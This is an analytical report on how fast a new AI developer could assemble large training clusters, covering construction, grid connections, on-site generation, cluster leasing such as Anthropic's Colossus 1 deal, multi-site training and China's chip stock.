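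Temporary equipment has to be replaced later, which can take computing capacity offline. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 dropped from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e in September 2025, while crews replaced air-cooled chillers with permanent cooling towers. The site was back to full capacity by November. A rival in a hurry would probably accept such a temporary loss, but it should avoid making the swap during a training run.

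xAI also built quickly because it was willing to take risks with permits. Mississippi regulators let it run turbines for up to 12 months without a permit, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. The original permit for Colossus 1 covered 15 gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 at the peak, according to Cleanview, a data company. The Southern Environmental Law Center appealed against the gas permit. xAI has since removed the temporary turbines as substations came online, so it needed them less by the time opponents could have won. A regulator could shut off power to a company with less local support, leaving billions of dollars of chips idle.

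xAI's speed was not a one-off. In November 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues counted 3.6 GW under construction at several SpaceX sites and suggested that SpaceX may be the fastest data center builder in the world.

### What slows builds in 2026

Electricians are hard to find, and fitting out a data center takes many of them. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, estimated in 2025 that the US would need half a million new electricians over the following decade. An apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so higher wages mostly move electricians from one site to another. A rival can outbid its neighbors for a crew, but it would struggle to staff a gigawatt campus in a rural county where few electricians live.

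A single missing piece of electrical equipment can also delay a hall that is otherwise finished. Lovely advises contractors to coordinate orders for switchgear, transformers and generators with both the construction schedule and the delivery of power. A rival has to order much of this equipment before it has a building to put it in. In February 2026, five buildings at New Carlisle had roofs but still lacked a few complete generators, and Epoch AI judged that they were probably not operating yet.

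Lovely also warns about owners who ask for a fast build before they have a firm date for electricity. They may end up with a finished building they can't power.

A lack of financing can stop a project that has everything else it needs. Epoch's standard cost for the building, land and utility works is $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, excluding chips. When xAI was building Colossus 2, Ontiveros and colleagues reported that the company had its allocation of GPUs from Nvidia but still had to raise the money to buy them. A rival that wants to move fast has to commit to land, equipment and contractors before it can show investors a working site.

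Plans also change during construction. In May 2026, satellite images of Fairwater Wisconsin showed crews regrading part of the site for a nine-building design in place of the original. Epoch AI allows two years from then for the buildings to open. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put the added capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW project. A rival that only wants to reproduce one model may save some time because it has less reason to redesign its site for newer chips partway through.

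Local opposition has grown quickly this year. In June, Chang (2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*) reported more than 300 temporary and permanent bans since 2023, most of them from 2026. By August the total had passed 500 (Tom's Hardware, *AI data center bans surge past 500 nationwide*), though the two counts may use different definitions. Most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). In California, local governments had passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans since June (Ortiz, 2026, *California cities pull the plug on data centers*). Towns and councils have had more success restricting data centers than state legislatures, where bills have struggled to pass (Collins, 2026, *As data center worries grow, here is every US state*).

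Five hundred data center bans leave plenty of places to build. Even if each came from a different place, they would cover little more than 1% of the roughly 39,000 counties, cities and townships in the US. The bans are also mostly in metropolitan areas, while two-thirds of new facilities are going elsewhere (Tilton, 2026, *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*). But a rival needs a county with both spare electricity and a willing council, which narrows the choice a lot.

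Local bans on new data centers probably hurt newcomers more than established developers. Lordstown, Ohio, which has a small Stargate site, banned future data centers, but such a ban does little to slow a company that is already building. A newcomer could buy land and then face a county moratorium before getting its permits. It might do better to buy a stalled project. SynMax expects roughly 400 projects to miss their 2026 dates, and some of them presumably have land and permits but lack the money to continue, which a well-funded rival could supply immediately.

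## How long electricity takes, from the grid and on site

A large new grid connection in the US usually takes two to four years, and the wait in Northern Virginia can reach seven. A newcomer could get accelerators in roughly 4 to 18 months, depending on the size of the cluster, so if it relies on a new connection, it will probably have them long before it can switch them on. Generating electricity on site can avoid much of the wait, but some of the equipment also takes years to arrive.

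### What a utility does with the request

Time to power runs from the connection request to the day the utility can deliver the contracted electricity. Lovely puts it at 12 to 18 months in 2022 and four years or more now. In that time, the utility has to work through several steps:

| Step | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Load study | Engineers simulate the grid with the new user on it | 3–12 months |
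| Upgrade plan and contract | The utility designs the upgrades, divides the cost and takes a deposit | 3–12 months |
| Equipment orders | Manufacturers build transformers and circuit breakers | 2–4 years for large transformers |
| Substation and short lines | Crews build the connection, partly while equipment is on order | 1–2 years |
| Long transmission lines, if the area needs them | Planning, permits, land and construction | 5–10 years or more |

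The transformer figure is Lovely's. The other ranges are rough, and utilities differ a lot.

The load study simulates the grid under bad conditions, such as a power line failing on the hottest afternoon of the year while the data center runs at full load. If a line overloads or voltage becomes unstable in the simulation, the utility must either fix the problem before connecting the data center or limit how much power it can draw.

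Large transformers are often the slowest item to buy. They reduce the high voltage of transmission lines to a level the site can distribute, and manufacturers build them largely to order. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks in mid-2025, about two and a half years, which is within Lovely's range. DCNN's *Global data centre build-out projected to require $3tn* puts the global average wait for data center equipment in general at 33 weeks.

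A utility that orders transformers only after a year of studies and contracts will need three to five years in total. A rival could save time by reserving transformers before the studies are finished. It would risk buying transformers with the wrong specifications, but each costs a few million dollars, which is little compared with the billions the cluster costs.

Money speeds up long transmission lines much less. *The Texas Flex* (Rhodes and Weber, 2026) describes a plan for new high-voltage lines across Texas. Planning for a larger buildout in the west of the state started in 2022, and Rhodes and Weber expect the full system to be running in the early to mid 2030s. A rival should therefore avoid any site that needs a new long transmission line.

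### Where the four-year average applies

The usual figure of four years comes from the 2026 outlook by JLL, a real estate company. Lovely gives it as the national average, and FacilitiesNet's *Data Center Vacancy Holds at 1%* applies it to most regions. But DCNN limits it to primary markets, and CoStar limits it to the largest US data center markets. Area Development's *2026 Data Center Outlook* gives a lower range of two to four years for core markets.

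The narrower reading is more plausible, because developers are already moving to places with more available power. Steele (2026) reports in *Data center demand exceeds expectations* that 77% of the capacity under development in North America is now in newer markets such as West Texas, Ohio, Louisiana and the Carolinas. A rival that can build anywhere would probably get power faster than the average in crowded markets, but it would still need a site where both the power plants and the local lines have spare capacity.

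Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, has the longest waits. Lovely gives an average of seven years for a 100 MW connection. That figure may be closer to the maximum, since Dominion Energy, the main local utility, said in 2024 that projects above 100 MW could take up to seven years. Northern Virginia still added more than a gigawatt in 2025, largely for developers who had secured their power years earlier.

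Dominion belongs to PJM, the grid that serves 13 eastern states and Washington, DC. PJM's utilities handle large requests individually, so there is no PJM-wide figure for the wait. Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026) describes an order in which federal regulators question whether PJM's rules adequately cover the application and study process.

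PJM is also running short of power plants. In its December 2025 auction for the year starting in June 2027, it bought about 6.6 GW less capacity than its reliability target required. A utility there could finish a rival's substation on time and still be unable to promise the cluster electricity at every hour.

### 446 gigawatts requested, 6 operating

Texas has the largest published queue. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for about 90% of the state's demand, had received requests for 445.8 GW by April 2026. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* breaks the total down:

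| Stage | Capacity | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 GW | 72% |
| Under review by ERCOT | 93.7 GW | 21% |
| Planning requirements met | 22 GW | 5% |
| Approved to connect, not yet operating | 3.2 GW | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 GW | 1.3% |

For every gigawatt in operation, ERCOT had approved about 1.5 GW and developers had requested 76 GW. lli-radar's *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live*, which compiles ERCOT's slides, gives only 3.9 GW operating in March. The difference may come from how ERCOT measures use. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) adds up each site's highest consumption, even if the sites peaked at different times, which gives a higher figure than their highest combined use.

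Most of the requests in this queue will never become data centers, so no developer faces the wait of many decades that comes from dividing the queue by the rate of new connections. Rhodes and Weber calculate that serving every request by 2033 would require all new power plants in the US, built at about twice the recent pace.

Data Center Frontier points out that a project can enter the queue long before it has financing, a finished design or a committed customer. Developers can also file for several locations and build at whichever connects first, so one real project may appear in the queue several times.

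The total can jump even when data centers aren't waiting longer to connect. According to lli-radar, it rose by 172 GW in March 2026, mainly because ERCOT added 137 newly received submissions for about 140 GW.

Speculative requests do cause delays, though. ERCOT used to study each project separately, assuming that the projects ahead of it would go forward, so a change to any of those could invalidate the study. Rhodes and Weber describe projects stuck in an endless cycle of restudies. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reports that ERCOT had built the system for 40 to 50 projects and then received 225 new requests.

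### Two queues that articles mix up

Many articles about data center delays mistakenly quote figures from the queue of power plants and batteries waiting to connect to the grid. Grid operators keep this queue separate from the one for large loads, such as data centers, and it is much older and better documented. Its best-known figure is the national total, which was more than 2,060 GW at the end of 2025, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Lovely cites this total when explaining why data centers wait, although it includes no data centers.

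In Texas, the queues for power plants and large loads are easy to confuse because they are nearly the same size. New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW* puts the power-plant queue at 452 GW, only 14 GW more than the large-load queue in late May. Waits of five years or more for a new solar farm or gas plant are a poor guide to the wait for a data center, because the two go through different studies and need different upgrades. Delays for plants still affect data centers indirectly, since an area that can't connect new plants will eventually run out of power for new users.

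### Texas starts sorting its queue

A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, made it harder to hold a place in the queue without a real project. It mainly covers new users above 75 MW, who have to pay more of the cost up front, disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, and be able to cut their demand in an emergency.

ERCOT then replaced its one-by-one studies with a single study of many projects, called Batch Zero. It will offer each project a certain number of megawatts per year and list the upgrades needed for more. On 28 July, ERCOT held requests for almost 500 GW (ERCOT, 2026). About 205 GW qualified for Batch Zero. Another 274 GW, from 315 projects, had no qualifying study, and 20 GW dropped out because the developers hadn't submitted a computer model of how their site would behave during a grid disturbance.

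A project that gets into the batch may still wait years for much power. CSIS's *The Texas Energy Reference Design* (2026), written last spring, projected the first guaranteed power in 2028 at the earliest and full power for many projects only in 2033. A project's first offer might be too small to run even one building.

Politics has added to the delay. On 3 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused new data center connections until ERCOT and the state's utility commission had audited the projects. The audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center load, according to Patel (2026), who also reports an estimate by the research firm BNEF that it could cost projects up to $15 billion. ERCOT missed its August deadline for classifying projects and issued conditional classifications on 3 September (Baker Botts 2026). It aims to complete the audit by December (Walton 2026).

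A rival that applied today would be too late for Batch Zero and would have to wait for the next batch, which ERCOT plans to launch around June 2027. If that batch moves as fast as Batch Zero was supposed to, the first guaranteed power would come around the start of 2029, about two years from now. A full gigawatt could take much longer.

The new fees would be a small expense for a well-funded rival. CSIS describes a proposed deposit of $50,000 per megawatt, followed by a nonrefundable fee of the same size. For a site as large as Colossus 2, each would be about $87 million, or 0.2% of the cluster's cost. A serious newcomer would gain more than it paid if the fees drove out speculators.

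### Faster connection for users who accept cuts

Grids are sized for the few hours of highest demand each year, so they have spare capacity most of the time. A data center that agrees to use less power during those hours can therefore connect before the utility finishes its upgrades. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that US grids could take about 76 GW of new demand if the new users agreed to cut their yearly use by 0.25%, and 126 GW if they agreed to cut it by 1%.

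ERCOT has designed one such option alongside Batch Zero. Part of a site's demand gets guaranteed power, and ERCOT can turn the rest down at five-minute intervals, much as it does with power plants. As the upgrades are completed, the flexible part becomes guaranteed too. A second option, still under consideration in July, is for sites with their own generators. The site's operator promises never to draw more than a fixed amount from the grid, and ERCOT plans for that amount instead of the site's full demand.

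Rhodes and Weber note that a cut costs a user much more than it costs a power plant, because the user loses whatever the electricity would have produced. An AI cluster would still lose less by accepting occasional cuts than by waiting for guaranteed power. Spread over five years, the roughly $47 billion cost of Colossus 2 comes to about $1.1 million an hour. Losing power for 1% of the year, or 88 hours, would waste $94 million, while leaving the finished cluster idle for one month would waste about $780 million.

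Training suits this arrangement well because developers regularly save the state of a run, so they can pause it and continue later. Cuts of 1% would add about a day to a three-month run, or more if the run fell in the months when the grid was under the most strain. A company that serves customers around the clock can't pause as freely.

Most grids outside Texas are under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify their rules for large users or change them, and gave them 60 days to respond. The reforms it listed include faster studies, clearer rules for data centers next to power plants, and new services for flexible users. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026) gives interim service and service without a full guarantee as examples of these new services.

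The Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the central US, is further along. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026) notes that FERC approved its special process for large users in January and a conditional version in June. The January process is meant to complete studies in about 90 days. A rival could save many months there, but faster studies don't shorten the wait for transformers.

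These reforms are too new to have shortened the averages much, but a rival could already ask for similar terms. JLL's *Data center sector enters hyperdrive as Texas prepares to dethrone Virginia* reports that developers who offer flexible demand, phased power or backup generation can often connect sooner.

### Generating electricity on the site

On-site generation avoids the wait for a grid connection, but generators also have waiting lists. The delivery times below are estimates for an order placed in late 2026. They are based mostly on orders and company statements from 2025 and early 2026, so the longer end of each range is the safer guide.

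| Equipment | Size of one unit | Units for 1 GW | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbine | about 430 MW | 3 | about 4 years |
| Small gas turbine | 16–50 MW | 20–63 | 1.5–3 years new, months if rented |
| Reciprocating engine | 2.5–19 MW | 53–400 | 8–24 months |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | about 3,100 | 2–4 months for the first 50–100 MW, a year or more for 1 GW |
| Battery | about 2 MW for two hours | about 530 | 6–12 months |

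GE Vernova, a leading maker of the large gas turbines used in ordinary power plants, ended 2025 with 83 GW of orders and reserved production slots. It planned to reach an output of about 20 GW a year in mid-2026. At that rate, a new buyer would wait about four years. The wait could be shorter if other buyers give up their slots, but a rival can't count on that.

Smaller turbines arrive sooner, and many are adapted from jet engines. Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene site, ordered 29 turbines of this type from GE Vernova, with a total capacity of nearly 1 GW. It has also ordered turbines from Boom Supersonic, a startup developing an airliner, with the first deliveries planned for 2027. Boom has no record of making power equipment, so the order suggests how scarce turbines have become. Other companies rent out turbines on trailers, which can start within weeks of reaching a site, but a customer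 needs to find ones that nobody else has reserved.

Reciprocating engines are piston engines, like those in cars, but they burn natural gas. In January 2026, Caterpillar announced an order for 2 GW of them for a campus in West Virginia, with deliveries scheduled from September 2026 to August 2027, 8 to 19 months after the announcement. Wärtsilä, a Finnish maker of larger engines, booked an order in mid-2025 for 15 engines totaling 282 MW, for delivery in 2027. Engines look like the safest choice for a newcomer that wants several hundred megawatts of new equipment.

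Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it, so they emit little of the pollution that makes air permits difficult. Bloom Energy, the main supplier for data centers, said it delivered a system to Oracle in 55 days. But Bloom planned to be able to make only 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. A rival that needed 1 GW would have to get half of that annual output, in competition with customers who signed earlier.

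Batteries can cover short power cuts and absorb sudden swings in demand, which can be large because thousands of chips start and stop calculating together. They can't replace the other equipment because they don't generate electricity. Running a 1 GW site through a four-hour cut would take 4 GWh of storage, or about 1,000 of Tesla's large battery units. With those, a rival could accept a flexible grid connection and keep training through most of the cuts.

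Crews also need months to install the generators after delivery, and a site that relies on them entirely needs spares. If one of three large turbines fails, the site loses a third of its power, so a careful builder would want a fourth. With 30 small turbines, three or four spares may be enough.

The site also needs a gas supply. A gigawatt of small turbines burns more than 200 million cubic feet a day, so a rival needs to build close to a major pipeline with spare capacity. A new pipeline branch can take a year or more to permit and build. Many small generators, however, produce electricity at a voltage the site can distribute directly, which avoids the wait for a large transformer.

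Cost rarely stops developers from generating their own power. New gas plants have recently cost up to about $2.5 billion per gigawatt, while the computing equipment they power costs about $38 billion per gigawatt. FacilitiesNet reports that developers still prefer a grid connection. Many use their own generators as a temporary source of power until they are connected to the grid, then keep them as backup.

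### How SpaceXAI powered Memphis

The former Electrolux factory that became Colossus 1 had only about 8 MW of grid power when xAI moved in. The local utility raised this to 50 MW in the summer of 2024. The cluster needed about 195 MW, so xAI supplied the rest with gas generators on trailers and used Tesla batteries to smooth out swings in power.

Colossus 1 received its first 150 MW from a new substation in May 2025, nine months after it began operating. At Colossus 2, using turbines at the old Duke Energy plant in Mississippi saved xAI more than a year. Much of that equipment came through a joint venture with Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a turbine rental company that already had turbines on order, so xAI avoided the normal wait.

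The Memphis dispute was about whether temporary turbines need air permits. County officials treated them as exempt if they stayed in one place for less than a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, argued that federal law has no such exemption for turbines as large as xAI's. It put the capacity of the company's 35 turbines at about 420 MW and estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. The nearest neighborhoods already had a lot of industrial pollution.

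In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, gave notice that it would sue xAI. Two weeks later the county issued the permit for 15 turbines totaling 247 MW. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency finalized a rule rejecting the exemption, the Guardian reported.

By then xAI had repeated the approach in Mississippi. In February 2026 the same opponents threatened to sue over 27 unpermitted turbines there, and in March the state approved permits for 41 turbines. Both clusters were already running when the regulators made these decisions.

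A rival shouldn't assume it could do the same. The federal rule has weakened xAI's argument for the exemption, and opponents elsewhere now know what to look for. Local officials in both states also wanted the project. A company without that support would have to allow time for an air permit, which can take a year or more for a large gas plant.

### The Gulf and Ireland

The wait depends heavily on how much spare electricity a country has and who decides where it goes. In the United Arab Emirates, state-backed companies supply the electricity and develop the data centers, so the government can put an AI campus ahead of other users. It announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi with US partners in May 2025 and planned to open the first 200 MW in 2026. Even if the opening slipped by a few months, the wait would be shorter than for most large US grid connections.

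The Emirates also has a 5.6 GW nuclear plant, plenty of gas, and land for solar power. One project, planned for completion in 2027, combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 GWh of batteries to supply 1 GW around the clock. Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, is pursuing a similar strategy and aims for about 1.9 GW by 2030. A rival with government backing in either country could easily wait longer for US permission to import the chips than for power.

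Data centers used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, and the grid operator has said it can't connect new ones around Dublin until about 2028. Under rules from December 2025, new data centers must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that can match their full demand. They must also meet 80% of their yearly use with new Irish renewable power.

The smallest reference cluster would need about 3% of Ireland's record peak demand of about 6 GW, and a site the size of Colossus 2 would need more than a quarter. For the larger site, a rival would effectively have to build a large power plant along with the data center, and might still have to wait for permission.

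### When power takes longer than the chips

A rival that needs a new connection from a busy US utility will almost always wait longer for power than for chips. For the smallest reference cluster, the grid connection takes two to four years and the accelerators take four to seven months. Waiting for power could also delay the chips, because Nvidia says it gives priority to customers whose sites are ready.

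For 100,000 or 300,000 H100e, a rival can avoid this delay if it finds an old factory or power plant with a working grid connection, or enough turbines to rent. Chips and construction then determine the total time. Some former industrial sites could supply about 195 MW, and a rival could combine a smaller connection with generators, as xAI did. It would have far fewer sites to choose from if it needed 480 MW.

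At the scale of Colossus 2, the total time depends on how early the rival orders generators. Chips would take 15 to 18 months. Engines and small turbines for 1,740 MW might take two years or more, including installation, unless the rival took over equipment that someone else had already ordered. Power would then still determine the total time, but it would take several months longer than the chips instead of several years longer.

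## Leasing or taking over computing capacity that already exists

A rival that leases or takes over a running cluster doesn't have to wait for chips, construction or electricity. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, and it probably had its models running there within about a month. xAI had taken 15 months to build the site up to that size.

### Ways to get a running cluster

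The waits below are rough estimates, counted from the day the owner agrees.

| Route | Wait | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting your own chips from serving users to training | days to weeks | Users lose service |
| Leasing from a cloud firm | weeks for a few thousand chips, months for tens of thousands | Other customers have booked most of the capacity |
| Taking over a whole site | 1–2 months | The owner has to be willing to leave |
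| Buying a company that owns a cluster | several months to more than a year | Shareholders, regulators and existing tenants |
| A state ordering its firms to pool their chips | weeks for the order, months to make it work | Different chips, owners and locations |

An attempt to buy a company for its computing capacity can easily fail. In July 2025 CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, agreed to buy the data center company Core Scientific, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the deal that October. SpaceX did get xAI's Memphis sites by merging with xAI in February 2026 (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*). But Elon Musk ran both companies, so that deal is a poor guide for an outside buyer.

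Diverting chips from serving customers only helps a company that already has a lot of chips and uses many of them for that purpose. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development and $2.7 billion on running models for users. Shifting all of the spending on users to research and development would have raised the research budget by two-thirds. Judging by spending earlier that year, the same shift would have added 27% at the Chinese developer MiniMax and only 5% at its competitor Z.ai.

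A company can also rent chips to serve its users and keep its own cluster for training. Musk's SpaceX is trying to serve Grok on rented GB300s that are already running, so that it can use all of Colossus 2's unleased capacity for training, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The rented chips can be spread across many small clusters because answering a user takes only a few chips.

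### How Anthropic got Colossus 1

Anthropic announced the deal on 6 May 2026 and expected access to more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs "within the month", according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic started using the site by 1 June. SpaceX's stock-market filing, which Willison (2026) quotes, allowed for capacity to ramp up through June. The wait was therefore one to two months from the announcement, plus the time the companies spent negotiating.

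Colossus 1, at 276,000 H100e, is close in size to the middle reference cluster, which takes 8 months to assemble as a fast build and 16 to 19 months as a new campus.

SpaceX told investors that leasing out Colossus 1 would earn money from unused capacity. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a less flattering account from Bloomberg, which reported that SpaceX had tried to connect the site to two campuses more than 10 miles away and had trouble with connection delays, an aging network and a mix of chip generations. SpaceX could move out because it had a better place to train at Colossus 2. A rival can't count on finding an owner with a better site to move to.

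The lease is weaker evidence about training. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic planned to use the capacity mainly for serving Claude subscribers. Serving is easier to move to a new site than a large training run. Still, xAI had reported running jobs on more than 150,000 of the site's GPUs in February 2025. About 200,000 of the chips are H100s and H200s, which have the same peak speed, so a tenant could train on those and use the newer chips for other work. The tenant would need a few more weeks to copy its data, adapt its software and test the network.

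Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at both Memphis sites. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) gives the original total as about 325,000 GPUs, which works out at $5.27 per GPU per hour. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so a tenant that received notice on its first day could still just finish a three-month training run.

### Larger leases and who pays for them

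Anthropic's maximum commitment under its deal with SpaceX was $84.5 billion by late September, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). It had risen to $120.5 billion by 10 November. The companies signed and amended the contracts between May and October, and SpaceX was due to deliver all the capacity by December, when the bill would reach about $3.1 billion a month.

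The filing doesn't list how many chips that money would rent, but rental prices allow a rough estimate. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that large customers like Anthropic pay about $10–12 an hour for a Blackwell chip. At that price, the extra $1.85 billion a month would rent 210,000 to 250,000 of them, or more than 500,000 H100e. Even the earliest contracts would be complete within about seven months, much sooner than a new campus of that size could be built. SpaceX could deliver this quickly because it was already building.

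Leasing capacity that doesn't exist yet saves much less time. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in US computing, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces most of the money. Investors committed $34.5 billion in debt financing to a company that buys more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Five project companies borrowed another $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of data center capacity.

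The first racks were arriving by August 2026. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the systems are delivered, and Epoch expected them to pay out about $24 billion by summer 2027. If so, Anthropic will have roughly 70% of the systems about 20 months after the announcement. The lease spared Anthropic from paying for everything up front, but it still had to wait for factories and builders. It saved some time by using developers that already had sites with permits and power connections, and by having them build in parallel.

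Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Investors lent Anthropic nearly $50 billion, although it had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the plan.

That conclusion probably doesn't apply to a newcomer. Broadcom, which profits when customers use more TPUs, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Google gave similar support for the buildings. Investors lent only $4.5 billion for the chips without such a promise, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on most of the rest, partly because the unprotected lenders are also repaid last. A rival that no big supplier wants to support would have to pay much more of the cost itself, though a state could provide the guarantee.

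### What was for rent in late 2026

Epoch AI notes that most of the world's AI computing capacity belongs to or serves someone other than the top frontier labs. In principle that leaves plenty to rent, but customers had already booked nearly all of it. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described clusters as hard to rent.

Short leases were especially scarce because chip owners' lenders prefer five-year leases backed by a strong company, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. Owners therefore promise their new chips to large labs before anyone else can rent them. Summarizing the firm's research, LongPort puts a typical long lease by a large lab at 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s for four or five years. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, that is 60,000 to 120,000 H100e, or about the size of the smallest reference cluster.

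The rental market loosened in November. Contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10%, the first monthly drop on record for most contracts, according to SemiAnalysis findings reported by 凤凰网. SpaceX cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to $10–12, according to Parekh. New supply explains at least part of the fall. An Nvidia program with smaller cloud firms is bringing more than 600 MW online, mostly for leases of one to three years, and the new rule on Chinese customers has left about 300 MW without tenants.

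Either of two current offers would give a newcomer half the capacity of the smallest reference cluster in two or three months. Buyers can now book 20,000 GB300s, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, starting in February 2027. SpaceX is also offering about 50,000 H200s for early 2027, at about $5 per GPU-hour, because Anthropic isn't renewing its lease on them.

Clusters much larger than this are still hard to find. Musk says prices are falling mainly for deployments of up to about 5,000 GPUs, while large clusters with fast internal networks keep getting more expensive. He rents out such clusters, so he has an interest in saying this, but his claim is consistent with SpaceX's own price cuts, which were for small clusters. A rival would need at least eight deployments of 5,000 Blackwell chips to match the smallest reference cluster.

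Renting a cluster for one training run costs much less than building one. At $10–12 per chip per hour, 40,000 Blackwell chips would cost $0.9–1.1 billion for three months, while the smallest reference cluster cost $5.3 billion to build. Three months on 500,000 H100e would cost $4.4–5.3 billion, if anyone offered that much at once. Owners usually want a longer commitment, so a rival that insisted on three months would probably pay more.

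### Training one model at several sites

The GB300s and H200s on offer are together equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. A rival would have to link the two groups of chips to train one model on both.

Chips working on the same copy of a model exchange results many times in each training step, so developers normally keep each copy within one site. Each site works through different data and calculates how its copy's weights should change. The sites then average these changes, which keeps the copies identical, and start the next step. The time this takes depends on the size of the model and the speed of the link:

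time per exchange = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ link speed

For a model with one trillion 16-bit weights, two sites must each send 16 terabits. The table below assumes that the chips compute for 20 seconds per step and sit idle during the exchange.

| Link speed | Time per exchange | Time lost if sites exchange every step | Time lost if they exchange every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 89% | 7% |
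| 1 terabit per second | 16 seconds | 44% | 0.8% |
| 10 terabits per second | 1.6 seconds | 7% | 0.1% |

Developers can do better than this by sending the first results while the chips are still computing the rest. A pair of optical fibers can carry tens of terabits per second, so the necessary links exist. But a rival has to lease the fiber, install equipment at both ends, and get both landlords to cooperate.

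The distance between sites matters less than the capacity of the network connecting them. Light travels through 1,000 km of fiber in about 5 milliseconds, which is negligible in a 20-second training step, so the 10 or so miles between SpaceX's campuses can't by themselves explain its trouble. The old network equipment, or software that made the sites communicate too often, seems a likelier cause. The mix of chips would also slow training, since the fastest chips have to wait for the slowest unless engineers give the faster ones more work.

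Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers in 2023, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it had done the same with GPT-4.5. Both companies could plan the sites and the links between them, which a rival renting from two unrelated owners can't. Nvidia tested a model with 340 billion weights on 3,072 GPUs in two data centers about 1,000 km apart, and reported in 2025 that it kept 96% of the speed of a single site. That was a speed test on far fewer chips than a frontier run needs.

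A rival with slow links between sites could let each site train separately for longer between exchanges of data. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before merging its changes with the others'. It matched ordinary training while sending 500 times less data, but the largest model in the original tests had only 400 million weights. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a model with 10 billion weights on up to 112 H100s across three continents, and kept the chips computing 83–96% of the time.

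Even if the chips stay busy, the model may need more training to reach the same quality, because its copies drift apart between merges. A rival with fast links could plausibly lose about 5% of its speed. One with slow links might lose little or a lot, and would find out only by training a large model this way.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, is easier to split across sites. Much of the computing goes into generating attempts, and separate sites can generate them independently if they periodically receive updated weights. Sending a trillion 16-bit weights over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes less than three minutes.

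### If China pooled its chips

A government could order its companies to give up chips for a single training run. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates how much China would have to work with. It adds up chips from four sources:

| Source | H100e |
|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
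| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million |

The total is for roughly the start of 2026 and has a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Sales data support the figures for legal purchases and Chinese-made chips. The other two figures are much less certain and come from simulations that repeatedly pick random values for the unknowns.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* estimates China's stock of AI chips from the work they do. It estimates that serving users takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s (H100e) running continuously. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so this work requires about 431,000 H100e. Training needs another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. ChinaTalk then assumes that only 20% of the chips China has acquired are in use at any time, which implies a total stock of 2.8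 million H100e.

The agreement between the two articles is weak evidence, even though they reached the same number independently. The 20% is a guess, and a guess of 30% would have given 1.9 million. The last step also seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips waiting for work. By ChinaTalk's figures, only about 270,000 H100e are computing on average. Dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million.

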